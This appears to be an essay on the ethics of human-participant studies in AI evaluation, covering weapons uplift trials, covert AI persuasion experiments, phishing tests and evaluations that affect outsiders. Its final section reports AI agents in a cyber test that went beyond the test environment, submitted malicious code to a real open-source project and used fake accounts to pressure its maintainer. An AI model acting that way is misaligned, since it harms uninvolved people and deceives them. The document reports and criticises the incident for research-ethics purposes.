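|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Chatbots of summer 2023 | No significant difference in the viability of biological attack plans (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Claude 4 models without safeguards | Scores 2.53 times the control group's with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
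| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | An unreleased model | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

Better models probably explain part of the apparent trend from 2024 to 2025, but RAND's teams also faced refusals, which Anthropic had removed for its own trial. Amazon found the least cause for concern in biology, where Anthropic had measured its large gain. After the radiological result, Amazon added training and filters before releasing the model, which no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

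### Training as a possible harm

Participants keep what they learn in a trial. In Active Site's laboratory, 95 of the 153 participants learned to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, and nine completed the whole core sequence. This is hard to call a harm, because universities teach the same techniques to large numbers of students every year without asking about their motives, and another 153 people make very little difference.

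That defence does not cover the planning studies, since no ordinary course asks students to plan a mass killing with a chatbot's help. A written plan is far from an attack, but its content is much closer to that of a real attack than anything in Active Site's laboratory. The planning studies may therefore carry the more serious information hazard, even though they look the safest because they involve no glassware or organisms.

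The more the AI helps participants in a trial, the more capable of causing harm they become. When researchers ask for approval, they can't know how large this effect will be. It would make sense to start with a few people and to set in advance a level of success at which the trial stops, as medical researchers do when a drug might prove dangerous.

Using safer substitutes and separate tasks reduces the hazard but makes the trials less realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether anyone could complete a real project, partly because they split up the workflow and supplied the equipment.

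### Choosing participants

Researchers screen volunteers mainly for the right level of skill. Active Site accepted adults who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, could attend throughout, and agreed to the safety rules. Gupta and colleagues also set a minimum, requiring at least one college-level course in a relevant subject for every field except nuclear weapons, because people with no training could not make use of the chatbot's guidance. This is sound science, but it selects the people to whom the guidance would be most useful.

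Neither set of criteria includes a test of intentions. Amazon's registration survey asked about citizenship and military affiliation, and staff vetted more than 2,000 registrants by hand, but the stated aim was to confirm that they met the knowledge criteria. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, drew on its own employees, whom it had presumably checked before hiring them.

A security check on applicants could turn away many harmless people without finding a dangerous one. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 means harm, and that a check catches 90% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 2,000 applicants, it would turn away about 100 harmless people, and there is roughly an 80% chance that none of the applicants meant harm. If the check relies on nationality or religion, most of the people wrongly turned away will come from particular groups, a kind of unfairness that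 the Belmont Report's principle of justice is meant to prevent. Those people would lose the pay and the training, and the trial would represent the public less well.

It seems fairer to limit what all participants can take away, by using supervised devices and harmless materials, and to run background checks only in studies where participants will see content that is dangerous in itself. Those checks should cover conduct, such as a record of violence, and applicants should have a chance to correct errors.

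Choosing participants for convenience is also unfair in another way. Few people with full-time jobs can give up four hours every weekday for eight weeks, and 81% of Active Site's participants were undergraduates. Most of those who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were paid staff. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study their employer is running, even when the consent form says they can.

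### Consent, pay and injury

Under US federal rules, researchers must tell participants the purpose of a study, what they will do in it, the foreseeable risks, how confidential their records will be, and that they can leave without penalty. In an uplift trial, researchers should also explain that the chatbot's safety filters are off and, where relevant, that the work concerns weapons. Participants, like question writers, should know in advance about anything they will have to keep secret.

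A consent form can say that the study is about biological misuse and that all the materials are harmless without revealing which step the researchers regard as the main obstacle for an attacker. Withholding small details that affect nobody's decision to take part is also defensible, as when Amazon gave its model a false name so that participants would not recognise it. Concealing the purpose of the whole study would be deception and would need a separate justification.

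Amazon's study poses risks to participants that a laboratory trial does not. Each participant received a page about an attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, took on that person's perspective, and wrote the plan in the first person. Some people would find this upsetting, particularly anyone who has lived through an attack. The exercise also leaves a document in which the participant appears to announce a mass murder. The researchers should keep every copy, give participants written proof that the document came from the study, and talk to them afterwards. Gupta and colleagues mention facilitators who checked on participants during the sessions, but not consent or debriefing.

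Romero-Severson and colleagues see an argument for rewards that imitate an attacker's motivation, but say that the amount paid must not be coercive or leave participants feeling indebted. Zhang and colleagues paid $50 an hour for coding tasks and $28 for the others, with no reward for good results on the written tasks. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and told participants that they would keep their earnings if they withdrew. A bonus at the end improves attendance, which a trial needs, but someone who becomes uneasy in week six would lose the bonus by leaving. Paying it in weekly portions would reduce the pressure to stay.

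A chatbot's wrong advice can injure participants. When the Los Alamos team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. That mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone, but a novice who trusted equally confident advice about a chemical or a centrifuge could get hurt. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend having someone watch participants at all times and using procedures in which no likely mistake can produce anything hazardous.

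Federal rules require consent forms for riskier studies to state whether treatment or compensation is available after an injury, but they do not require researchers to provide either. The methods section of Hong and colleagues covers training, consent and pay, but not who would bear the cost of an accident. A sponsor that chooses to put beginners in a laboratory with an unreliable AI model for guidance should pay the costs of any accident that results.

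### Who keeps the chat logs

Uplift trials record participants' work in detail. Active Site logged participants' searches and chatbot conversations, and used monitoring software to track which programs and documents they had open. Participants worked under animal nicknames such as "Wise Wolf" and their samples had separate codes, so the staff who assessed the results did not know whose they were.

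Removing names from a chat log does not make it anonymous. Over eight weeks, people mention their courses, their health and their friends, and their questions show what they failed to understand. With a commercial chatbot, the conversation also passes through the servers of the company whose product is being tested. Zhang and colleagues told participants to keep personal details out of their notes, but their paper lists the educational background of each of the ten people in the smaller group, and at least one entry is specific enough for an acquaintance to recognise the person.

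Logs from these trials can be hazardous as well as private. Amazon's study produced 6,829 conversations about planning attacks, and the most successful ones would be the most dangerous if leaked. Keeping few copies and deleting them early protects both privacy and security. But anyone who wants to check the results needs the logs, so researchers should tell participants at the start how long the logs will be kept and who may read them.

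### People recruited as a baseline

Many test results mean little without a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same task. This baseline can come from the control group in an uplift trial or from a panel of experts who answer the same questions as the chatbot.

These experts may not count as human subjects under the federal definition, since a team could argue that a virologist's answers only show how hard the questions are. But the published claim is usually about the people. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. Experts who agreed to answer questions within the shorter limit may not have agreed to be reported as scoring lower than novices with AI.

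Experts who provide a baseline should know what comparison the team plans to publish, and on what terms. They should also know whether a company will use their scores in deciding whether to release a product or in advertising it, and whether their written answers may later be used to train a model that does their kind of work. In a small speciality, the team should publish only average scores. Experts should get the same warning about hazardous content as other participants, since they are more able than novices to understand it.

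### What an ethics review board may weigh

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, requires a review board to weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study should produce. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as a research risk. The regulation gives a change in public policy as an example. The clause protects researchers whose findings might have consequences that a board dislikes.

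When a board reviews an uplift trial, it may count the value of knowing whether a chatbot helps people to make viruses in favor of approval, but it is not allowed to count against approval the chance that an attacker will read the paper and choose that chatbot. It can ask whether the gloves are adequate, whether the pay is coercive and whether the logs are secure.

It is less clear whether the regulation covers the risk that a participant will misuse the training. Misuse would arguably result from taking part in the study rather than from applying its findings, so the clause on long-range effects may not exclude it. But the regulation refers to risks to subjects, and the victims would be other people. Some boards would probably raise the matter anyway, but a research team should not rely on that, because a board of clinicians and lay members may have nobody who can judge the risk.

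Active Site's advisory board considered the risks to the public, which Advarra could leave out of its ethics review. This was a sensible division of labour, but no law required the advisory board, and the researchers could have published without one. Approval by an ethics review board is therefore weak evidence that a trial is safe for the public.

### Research that needs no approval

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company-funded study of whether a chatbot helps novices grow harmless bacteria usually falls outside both. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research on people within its borders. Universities often extend those standards to all their own studies. A company may also say that an internal product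 test is not research at all, since the Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

Los Alamos is a federal laboratory, and its own review board approved the pilot. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that privately funded studies may not need formal review, but recommend it as a way to establish legitimacy. Active Site, whose funders were private, obtained it. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, include an appendix on ethics but name no review board in it, and Gupta and colleagues do not mention one either. Review is therefore documented for a trial in which people made a precursor of insulin, but not for one in which 527 people planned mass-casualty attacks. Zhang's and Gupta's teams may have had approval and not reported it.

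This is partly because companies and non-profits often have no ethics review board. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Interviewees from industry and non-profits said the lack of formal ethics review made it harder to run studies with people, especially risky ones. One manager at a non-profit dealt with this by funding students at universities, which have review boards.

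Respondents to the survey rated ethics compliance at 1.0 as a barrier to human research on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Companies might object that compulsory review would slow down urgent safety work, but these ratings give that limited support. About 70% of respondents worked in universities, so the burden could be greater for a company with no review process in place. But commercial boards sell reviews to anyone, and a company that can pay hundreds of participants can afford one. The harder problem is keeping the review independent when the company is the board's customer.

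### Whether an inconclusive trial justifies its risks

Ethics review boards are wary of trials that are too small to answer their question, because participants then bear the risk and inconvenience for little benefit to anyone. To avoid this, Active Site's researchers chose the number of participants based on their expectation that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters who made separate predictions expected lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high for the novices in the trial.

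With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. By the usual approximation, a 90% chance of detecting that change would require about 440 people in each group. A trial that large would make the ethical problem worse, because it would mean training almost 900 strangers.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and settings vary too much for the usual tests of statistical significance, and that an uplift trial should instead describe in detail how people use AI and where it fails to help them. A success rate would hide details like their observation about the red button. But a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs some estimate of how much the model helps people, and a trial of ten people can't provide one.

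Active Site's trial seems justified by what its researchers knew beforehand. The physical risks were low, and the result was informative because it makes it unlikely that those models help novices enormously. A repeat with the same design and number of participants would be harder to defend, now that the trial has shown how rarely novices finish. A better trial would make the intermediate steps its main outcome. More people reach them, so the researchers would need fewer participants, and nobody would have to complete the most sensitive step for the trial to succeed.

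### The guidelines of May 2026

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. Most are about making results reliable, for example through random assignment, blind grading, registration in advance and reporting uncertainty. For new claims about the effects of AI, the paper recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, ten times stricter than the one Active Site used. At that level, detecting the doubling described above would take roughly 850 people in each group.

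Under Guideline 28, which covers ethics, researchers should obtain and report approval from a review board and follow the three Belmont principles. Participants should know that AI is involved and that the study records their interactions. They should be able to agree to some uses of their data and refuse others, and should answer questions to show they understood the consent form. Under other guidelines, researchers should report harms in both groups, such as loss of skill, over-reliance and psychological effects, and disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing.

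This is good advice for a trial of AI in an office or a classroom, but it has large gaps for a trial about weapons. It lists harms to participants and workplaces, but none to the potential victims of an attack. No guideline covers screening participants for possible misuse, teaching dual-use skills or handling hazardous transcripts. There are rules for pausing a trial when the data are poor, but none for stopping one because participants are succeeding too well.

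The guidelines are meant for AI trials of every kind, which explains the gaps, and according to the paper, the framework needs expert review and pilot testing before anyone relies on it. Some of the advice would do harm if a team testing for dangerous abilities followed it literally. For example, Guideline 28 recommends offering the control group AI access after the study, as a matter of fairness. In a trial with unfiltered models, this would double the number of people who receive the dangerous help. The team could offer the ordinary public version instead.

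Under Guideline 22, researchers should deposit data on individual participants in a public repository, along with all study materials and AI prompts, and must remove identifying details. The guideline has no exception for hazardous content, so a team that applied it to a planning study could publish the attack plans with only identifying details removed.

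## Persuasion experiments, deception and consent

Telling participants that a chatbot will try to change their minds may well change the result of a persuasion experiment, whereas telling them that a trial is about growing cells does not make the cells easier to grow. People who expect manipulation may argue harder, or may give way to please the researchers. Teams that want to know how an AI system would affect unsuspecting people therefore have a reason to keep participants uninformed, which informed consent is meant to prevent.

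### What researchers may leave unsaid

Researchers deceive participants when they lead them to believe something false about a study, for example that an AI-run account belongs to a human. In incomplete disclosure, which is milder, they leave something out, such as the opinion a chatbot will argue for, but say nothing false. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, members of an internet forum assume they are talking to people, and a team that quietly adds AI accounts relies on that assumption without stating it.

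The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure if the research truly needs it, if any undisclosed risks are minimal, and if there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was really for, what the researchers held back, and why. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would work. They may not hide pain or severe distress that they expect to cause, and they must explain the deception by the time they finish collecting data.

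A waiver of consent lets researchers study people who have not agreed to take part. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that the 2009 text of the US rules sets for a waiver. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. The research must be impracticable without the waiver. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must also give participants the relevant information afterwards. The current rules add that researchers who use identifiable data must be unable to do the work without it. Boards can also waive debriefing, which Sen and colleagues say can happen in computer security research when the risk is small and the explanation itself might hurt the participant.

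For some low-risk studies, US rules let people agree in advance to be misled. The rules exempt brief, harmless experiments on adults' behaviour from most of their requirements. An experiment that involves deception qualifies for this exemption only if participants have agreed to take part knowing that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it.

### The Change My View experiment

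On Reddit's Change My View forum, members post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. A member whose view shifts awards a "delta" to the comment that changed it. Deltas give researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion among people who are not thinking about research.

Over several months from late 2024, a team at the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments there through accounts presented as human. Sen and colleagues recount that some accounts posed as rape survivors or therapists, and that the AI drew on what users had shared online. For some replies, the team had a second AI model guess the other person's age, gender, politics and similar traits from their past posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to any of this, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

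A faculty ethics committee at the university reviewed the plan in 2024. The university later said that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators said that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on general values, and that the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

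The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and told the forum's members in late April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

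Within days the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It added that the ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. By then an early summary had already circulated, with the reported finding that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

### Testing the defence

The Zurich researchers argued that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be in a natural setting, and that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had read every comment before posting it, to screen out harmful ones. People on this forum had also asked for counterarguments, which counts in the researchers' favour.

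The claim about social value is fair. Bo and colleagues say that studies with human participants are rare in AI safety, where researchers often use AI models to simulate human reactions instead. They add that the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks for governments, has called for experiments on AI manipulation. These are reasons to do more such studies, but they don't show that any of them must be secret.

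The US conditions for a waiver do not bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful standard. The risk to most readers was probably minimal, since one more comment in an argument rarely hurts anyone, but small exposures can have effects. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan (2023) in which asking people whether they agreed with conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered a conventional explanation as an alternative answer. The Reddit personas are more worrying than the average comment, because a survivor of rape might confide in an account that claims the same experience. A researcher who screens a comment in advance doesn't know who will reply to it.

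The study does worst on practicability. OpenAI had already tested its models on posts copied from the same forum, showing the AI's replies to evaluators rather than to the people who wrote the posts. The Zurich team could answer that evaluators' ratings are a poor measure of whether a reply changes someone's mind. Sen and colleagues are sympathetic to that kind of answer, because they ask whether an alternative would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism, and it often wouldn't. They also want researchers to document the alternatives they considered and explain why each was inadequate.

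Secrecy also weakened the study's evidence. The team could not survey people's opinions before and after, or easily ask them months later whether the change had lasted. It could not be sure that everyone who awarded a delta was human.

Looking only at risks to individuals also misses the harm to the forum. Change My View works because members believe that the person arguing with them is sincere. After April 2025, even members who had never read an AI comment had good reason to doubt this. That doubt does little harm to any one participant, so a review that adds up individual risks will barely count it.

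The study's social value was real and the risk to individuals was mostly low, but that is not enough to justify it. The committee's advice was sensible, and if the team had followed the part about platform rules, they would have had to cancel the experiment or ask the moderators first.

### Eight weeks of undisclosed argument

Researchers can measure covert persuasion using only people who have joined a study. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

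One group of 1,422 people received a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to add a sentence or two of argument when a conversation turned to subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation. Everyone else used the chatbot without the instruction, and at the end 632 of them were assigned to one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

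Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation. This was partly because the topic came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it.

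Velez and colleagues obtained consent at the start of the first survey. The form covered the length of the study, the pay, the set-up instructions and the possibility of exposure to persuasive information. It did not name the topic, and it is hard to see how the experiment could have worked if it had, because people would have watched for the topic. This is a good example of incomplete disclosure that the research needed, and everyone had still agreed to join a study and received a general warning.

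The safeguards were weaker elsewhere. The instruction was headed "Private confidential goals", and in tests the service's default model did not reveal its instructions when asked. A participant who asked the chatbot whether it had an agenda would probably not have learned the truth, and in that case incomplete disclosure comes close to deception.

The boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt, but the paper doesn't name the exemption. If it was the one for brief and harmless experiments, eight weeks is probably too long to count as brief.

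An earlier pilot on the same service raises a harder problem. For about a week in July 2026, when 4,423 people were enrolled, the chatbot gave some of them a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. Under the one-sided instruction, the chatbot left out harms unless the user raised them, and steered web searches towards favourable evidence. As a safeguard, the instruction told it to drop the advocacy if a user showed signs of distress.

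The pilot's overall effect on attitudes had faded by the final survey, nine weeks later. But for most of that time, people who had received the one-sided version were somewhat less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That is a skewed impression of the evidence on a health question, and some of them presumably have teenage children. A message at the end of the pilot could have corrected it, but it would also have revealed that the chatbot took hidden instructions, just before an experiment that depended on keeping those instructions secret.

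The researchers could have solved this by debriefing everyone about both experiments at the end. Their ethics section does not mention a debriefing, though they may have held one. The people who had the open conversation particularly needed it, because their views had just moved a long way, about five weeks before the midterm elections.

Velez and colleagues had also planned a second survey, four weeks after the first, to see how long the effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the effect was so small. That reason makes sense for the covert group, but the large effect most needed checking, and nobody now knows how long it lasted.

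### Champions, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and needed to conceal less. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and professional charity canvassers.

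The people being persuaded gave informed consent, and both Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, approved the study. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, because the results would otherwise have reflected people's feelings about machines as well as the quality of the arguments. The omission seems easy to justify, because participants knew they were in a study and nobody had to invent personal experiences.

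The AI models moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models no longer had an advantage over coached debaters.

In the fundraising experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The money was real, so the choice had consequences, but the worst that could happen to a participant was an impulsive gift of £1 to a children's charity. Other teams could limit risk in the same way.

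Accuracy is a bigger concern than money. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants. Among the 2,782 people who rated their policy opinions again, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

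The main text of the paper describes no debriefing. A standard debriefing, in which participants learn whether they talked to a machine, would not have been enough, because it does not correct the false claims they were told. The researchers fact-checked a sample of the conversations for their own analysis, so they could have sent at least those participants a list of corrections. Sending corrections should be a normal part of debriefing in persuasion studies. It would take little effort, and researchers could use it to study how well such corrections work after a conversation with an AI, which nobody knows.

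Participants also have an interest in what happens to their transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples and withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy. The transcripts often contain personal data, and a developer could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. Few people who agree to chat about immigration policy would expect their conversation to help train such a model.

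### How much a warning changes the result

The argument for secrecy is that informed participants would spoil the measurement. The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people in the open conversation clearly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them but still moved by 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

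Other results point the opposite way. Velez and colleagues cite one study in which people found a chatbot less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased, and another in which a short lesson about AI gave people some protection. Perhaps knowing that the author is a machine has little effect, while suspecting its motives has more. Noticing persuasion halfway through a chat also differs from reading a warning beforehand.

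A team can measure how much full disclosure distorts its results by giving half its recruits a consent form that names the topic and the aim, and the other half a more general form. If the two groups respond alike, later studies should use full disclosure. If they differ, the team knows roughly how large the distortion is and can correct for it. A review board could reasonably ask for a small trial of this kind before accepting that full disclosure would ruin a study.

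### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

Phishing uses fake messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Telling participants which message is fake would ruin the measurement, but researchers can still ask for consent to the study as a whole. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people who had volunteered for research, then asked them what had made the message seem trustworthy or suspicious. Of those who received fully AI-written emails, 54% clicked the link. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

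Asking for consent probably affects click rates, although the direction isn't obvious. Volunteers who expect something odd may be more careful than usual, but those waiting to hear from a research team may open messages they would normally delete. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the click rate itself, because everyone in the study had volunteered.

A fake email can also embarrass the person who falls for it. Researchers should therefore tell people privately, explain that the message was designed to fool them, and never pass individual results to an employer. The link should record only the click, not passwords. These precautions don't weaken the test, because they take effect after the click.

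### The consent decision tree, applied to a tram line

Sen and colleagues call studies like these "social challenge studies", by analogy with medical trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Their framework includes a decision tree for consent. A team might use it, for example, before testing whether AI accounts could turn the members of a town's online forum against a planned tram line.

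The first question in the tree is whether individual consent is possible. It may be, although the team is inclined to say no because the forum has 20,000 members, most of them anonymous. The study needs only a few hundred people, so the team could invite members to a private copy of the forum for three weeks and tell them that some accounts may be AI and may try to persuade them. If this would answer the research question, the team must ask each person for consent, and there is no case for a waiver.

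Suppose instead that the team wants to see how arguments spread between threads on the real forum. When individual consent is impossible, the tree's options are consent from a group or community, public notice, or a waiver from an independent review board. The team asks the moderators, who agree on condition that a notice with a simple way to opt out stays at the top of the forum.

This protects regular members better than occasional visitors, who may never see the notice. The moderators run the forum, but members haven't authorised them to consent to experiments on their behalf. Sen and colleagues accept this and say group consent doesn't relieve researchers of their own responsibility. The team would still need the board's waiver for people who missed the notice.

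The team next considers the questions about deception and delayed debriefing. In a small town, a username and a complaint about one street may be enough to identify a participant, so the team drops its plan to tailor arguments to people's past posts. The study might also harm people by making neighbours fall out over a quarrel that a machine started, and if town councillors read the forum, it could affect whether the tram gets built. The team therefore switches to a tram line that the council has already cancelled.

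When the study ends, the team can inform people and let them opt out by labeling every AI comment, messaging everyone who replied to one, correcting any false claims, and offering to delete their replies from the data. If the team couldn't reach most of these people, it should hesitate to start the study.

The decision tree has improved the study considerably, mainly by making the team answer questions in order. Its weak point is the first question, whether individual consent is possible. Answering no opens all the easier routes, and the researchers have the most to gain from that answer. The Zurich team believed that its study was not feasible with consent. Someone outside the project should answer this question, preferably someone who has run studies with recruited participants and knows what such studies can measure.

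### Using data that nobody agreed to give

The Zurich researchers chose not to publish their results, but other teams will face the same choice. The argument for using such data is that the participants have already been deceived, and discarding the results does not undo that. Another team may also repeat the experiment on new people to learn the same thing. The university made a similar argument at first, when it said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

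The argument against publishing results obtained without consent is that it encourages more such studies. Academics build careers on publications, so if journals accept the results, researchers will learn that they can skip consent and apologise later. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, says that journals should not accept reports of research that breached it. There is also a duty to the participants, who never chose to contribute, and each further use of their replies repeats the failure to ask them.

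The case for use is strongest when the data could prevent serious harm and nobody could obtain them honestly. The Zurich data from Reddit are far from meeting that standard. Researchers have lost very little by not using them, because experiments with consenting participants had already shown in 2024 that chatbots could change people's minds about conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested AI against much stronger human competition, recording opinions before and after each conversation.

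Researchers in this position could ask for permission afterwards, by messaging everyone who replied to an AI comment and analysing only the data of those who agree. The angriest people would refuse, so the remaining sample might be of little use for measuring how persuasive the AI had been. If so, the team would have to accept losing that result.

Even if the findings are refused publication, the team should disclose what it did, and it can give a full account without getting credit for a discovery. Members of the forum need to know which comments were fake, and other ethics committees can learn from how the team failed to follow this committee's advice. Nobody can now withdraw the figure of three to six times, and anyone who repeats it should say how the researchers got it.

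## People and organisations affected by tests they never joined

The Zurich team chose the forum where its AI accounts would argue, but testers may not know beforehand whom a test will affect. Many tests now use AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Such a test may affect, without their consent, anyone the agent can reach, including a website owner, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a company that has never heard of the test.

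### The flawed Linux patches

The best-known precedent, from outside AI, dates from August 2020, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes, or "patches", to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* recounts that they used false identities to test whether a malicious contributor could get a weakness past the reviewers. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that there were four patches, that one turned out to be valid, and that none got past review.

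The researchers and their ethics review board apparently concluded that their study was not an experiment on human beings, according to *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), a post on the community site MetaFilter. The federal definition of a human subject gives that conclusion some support, since the team could say it was studying how the project checks code rather than the people who check it, but the checking consists of people reading patches and answering emails.

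In the readers' comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of four researchers who had complained to the conference about the paper wrote that any harm from an experiment without consent is unethical, "wasted time included". The kernel developer Theodore Ts'o also rejected the university's claim that the rules on human subjects did not apply. He suggested that the university had a financial motive, because the National Science Foundation had funded the work and admitting that the rules applied could have cost the university its grant money. Another reader thought the outrage was overdone, because by the same reasoning a shop that varies its prices is experimenting on its customers.

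That comparison is fair if the only harm was four misleading emails, but more harm followed. In April 2021 the university's researchers sent more patches, this time in good faith but of poor quality. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. Kernel developers then rechecked the group's earlier work, and the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked 85 of them for it. If each spent only one day, the four patches led to 85 days of extra work for other people.

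The reviewers stopped every flawed patch in the study. The Linux Foundation still asked for a full account of the patches and the paper's withdrawal, as Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, and the university called the project "inappropriately designed".

### A government test reaches a real maintainer

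In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unintentionally imposed on an open-source project in much the same way. It was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, and it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

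AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with alignment training.

AISI says that the attempts failed and that it has found no real-world harm from them, though it adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, was among those who were vigilant, and warned the maintainer about the code. In SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir recalls that he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts argued with him in public. He did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and he ran the code in his own isolated environment to make sure.

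By the standard that critics of the Linux study applied, the test harmed Demir and the maintainer because it took up their time and deceived them. AISI's statement is accurate only if "harm" means something like a compromised computer or stolen data.

AISI handled the incident better once it knew about it. Staff stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and tell the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted Demir and the maintainer.

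AISI also accepts much of the responsibility. It concedes that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and that it was too slow to reconsider. It also describes the set-up as common practice in the field, which explains the mistake, but a maintainer who had no say in that practice has no reason to accept this as an excuse.

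In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic promised an investigation and called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In the quoted part, Anthropic does not address what a developer owes the people its model deceived. AISI chose the network and the task, but Anthropic built the model and let AISI run it without filters, so each could reasonably hold the other responsible.

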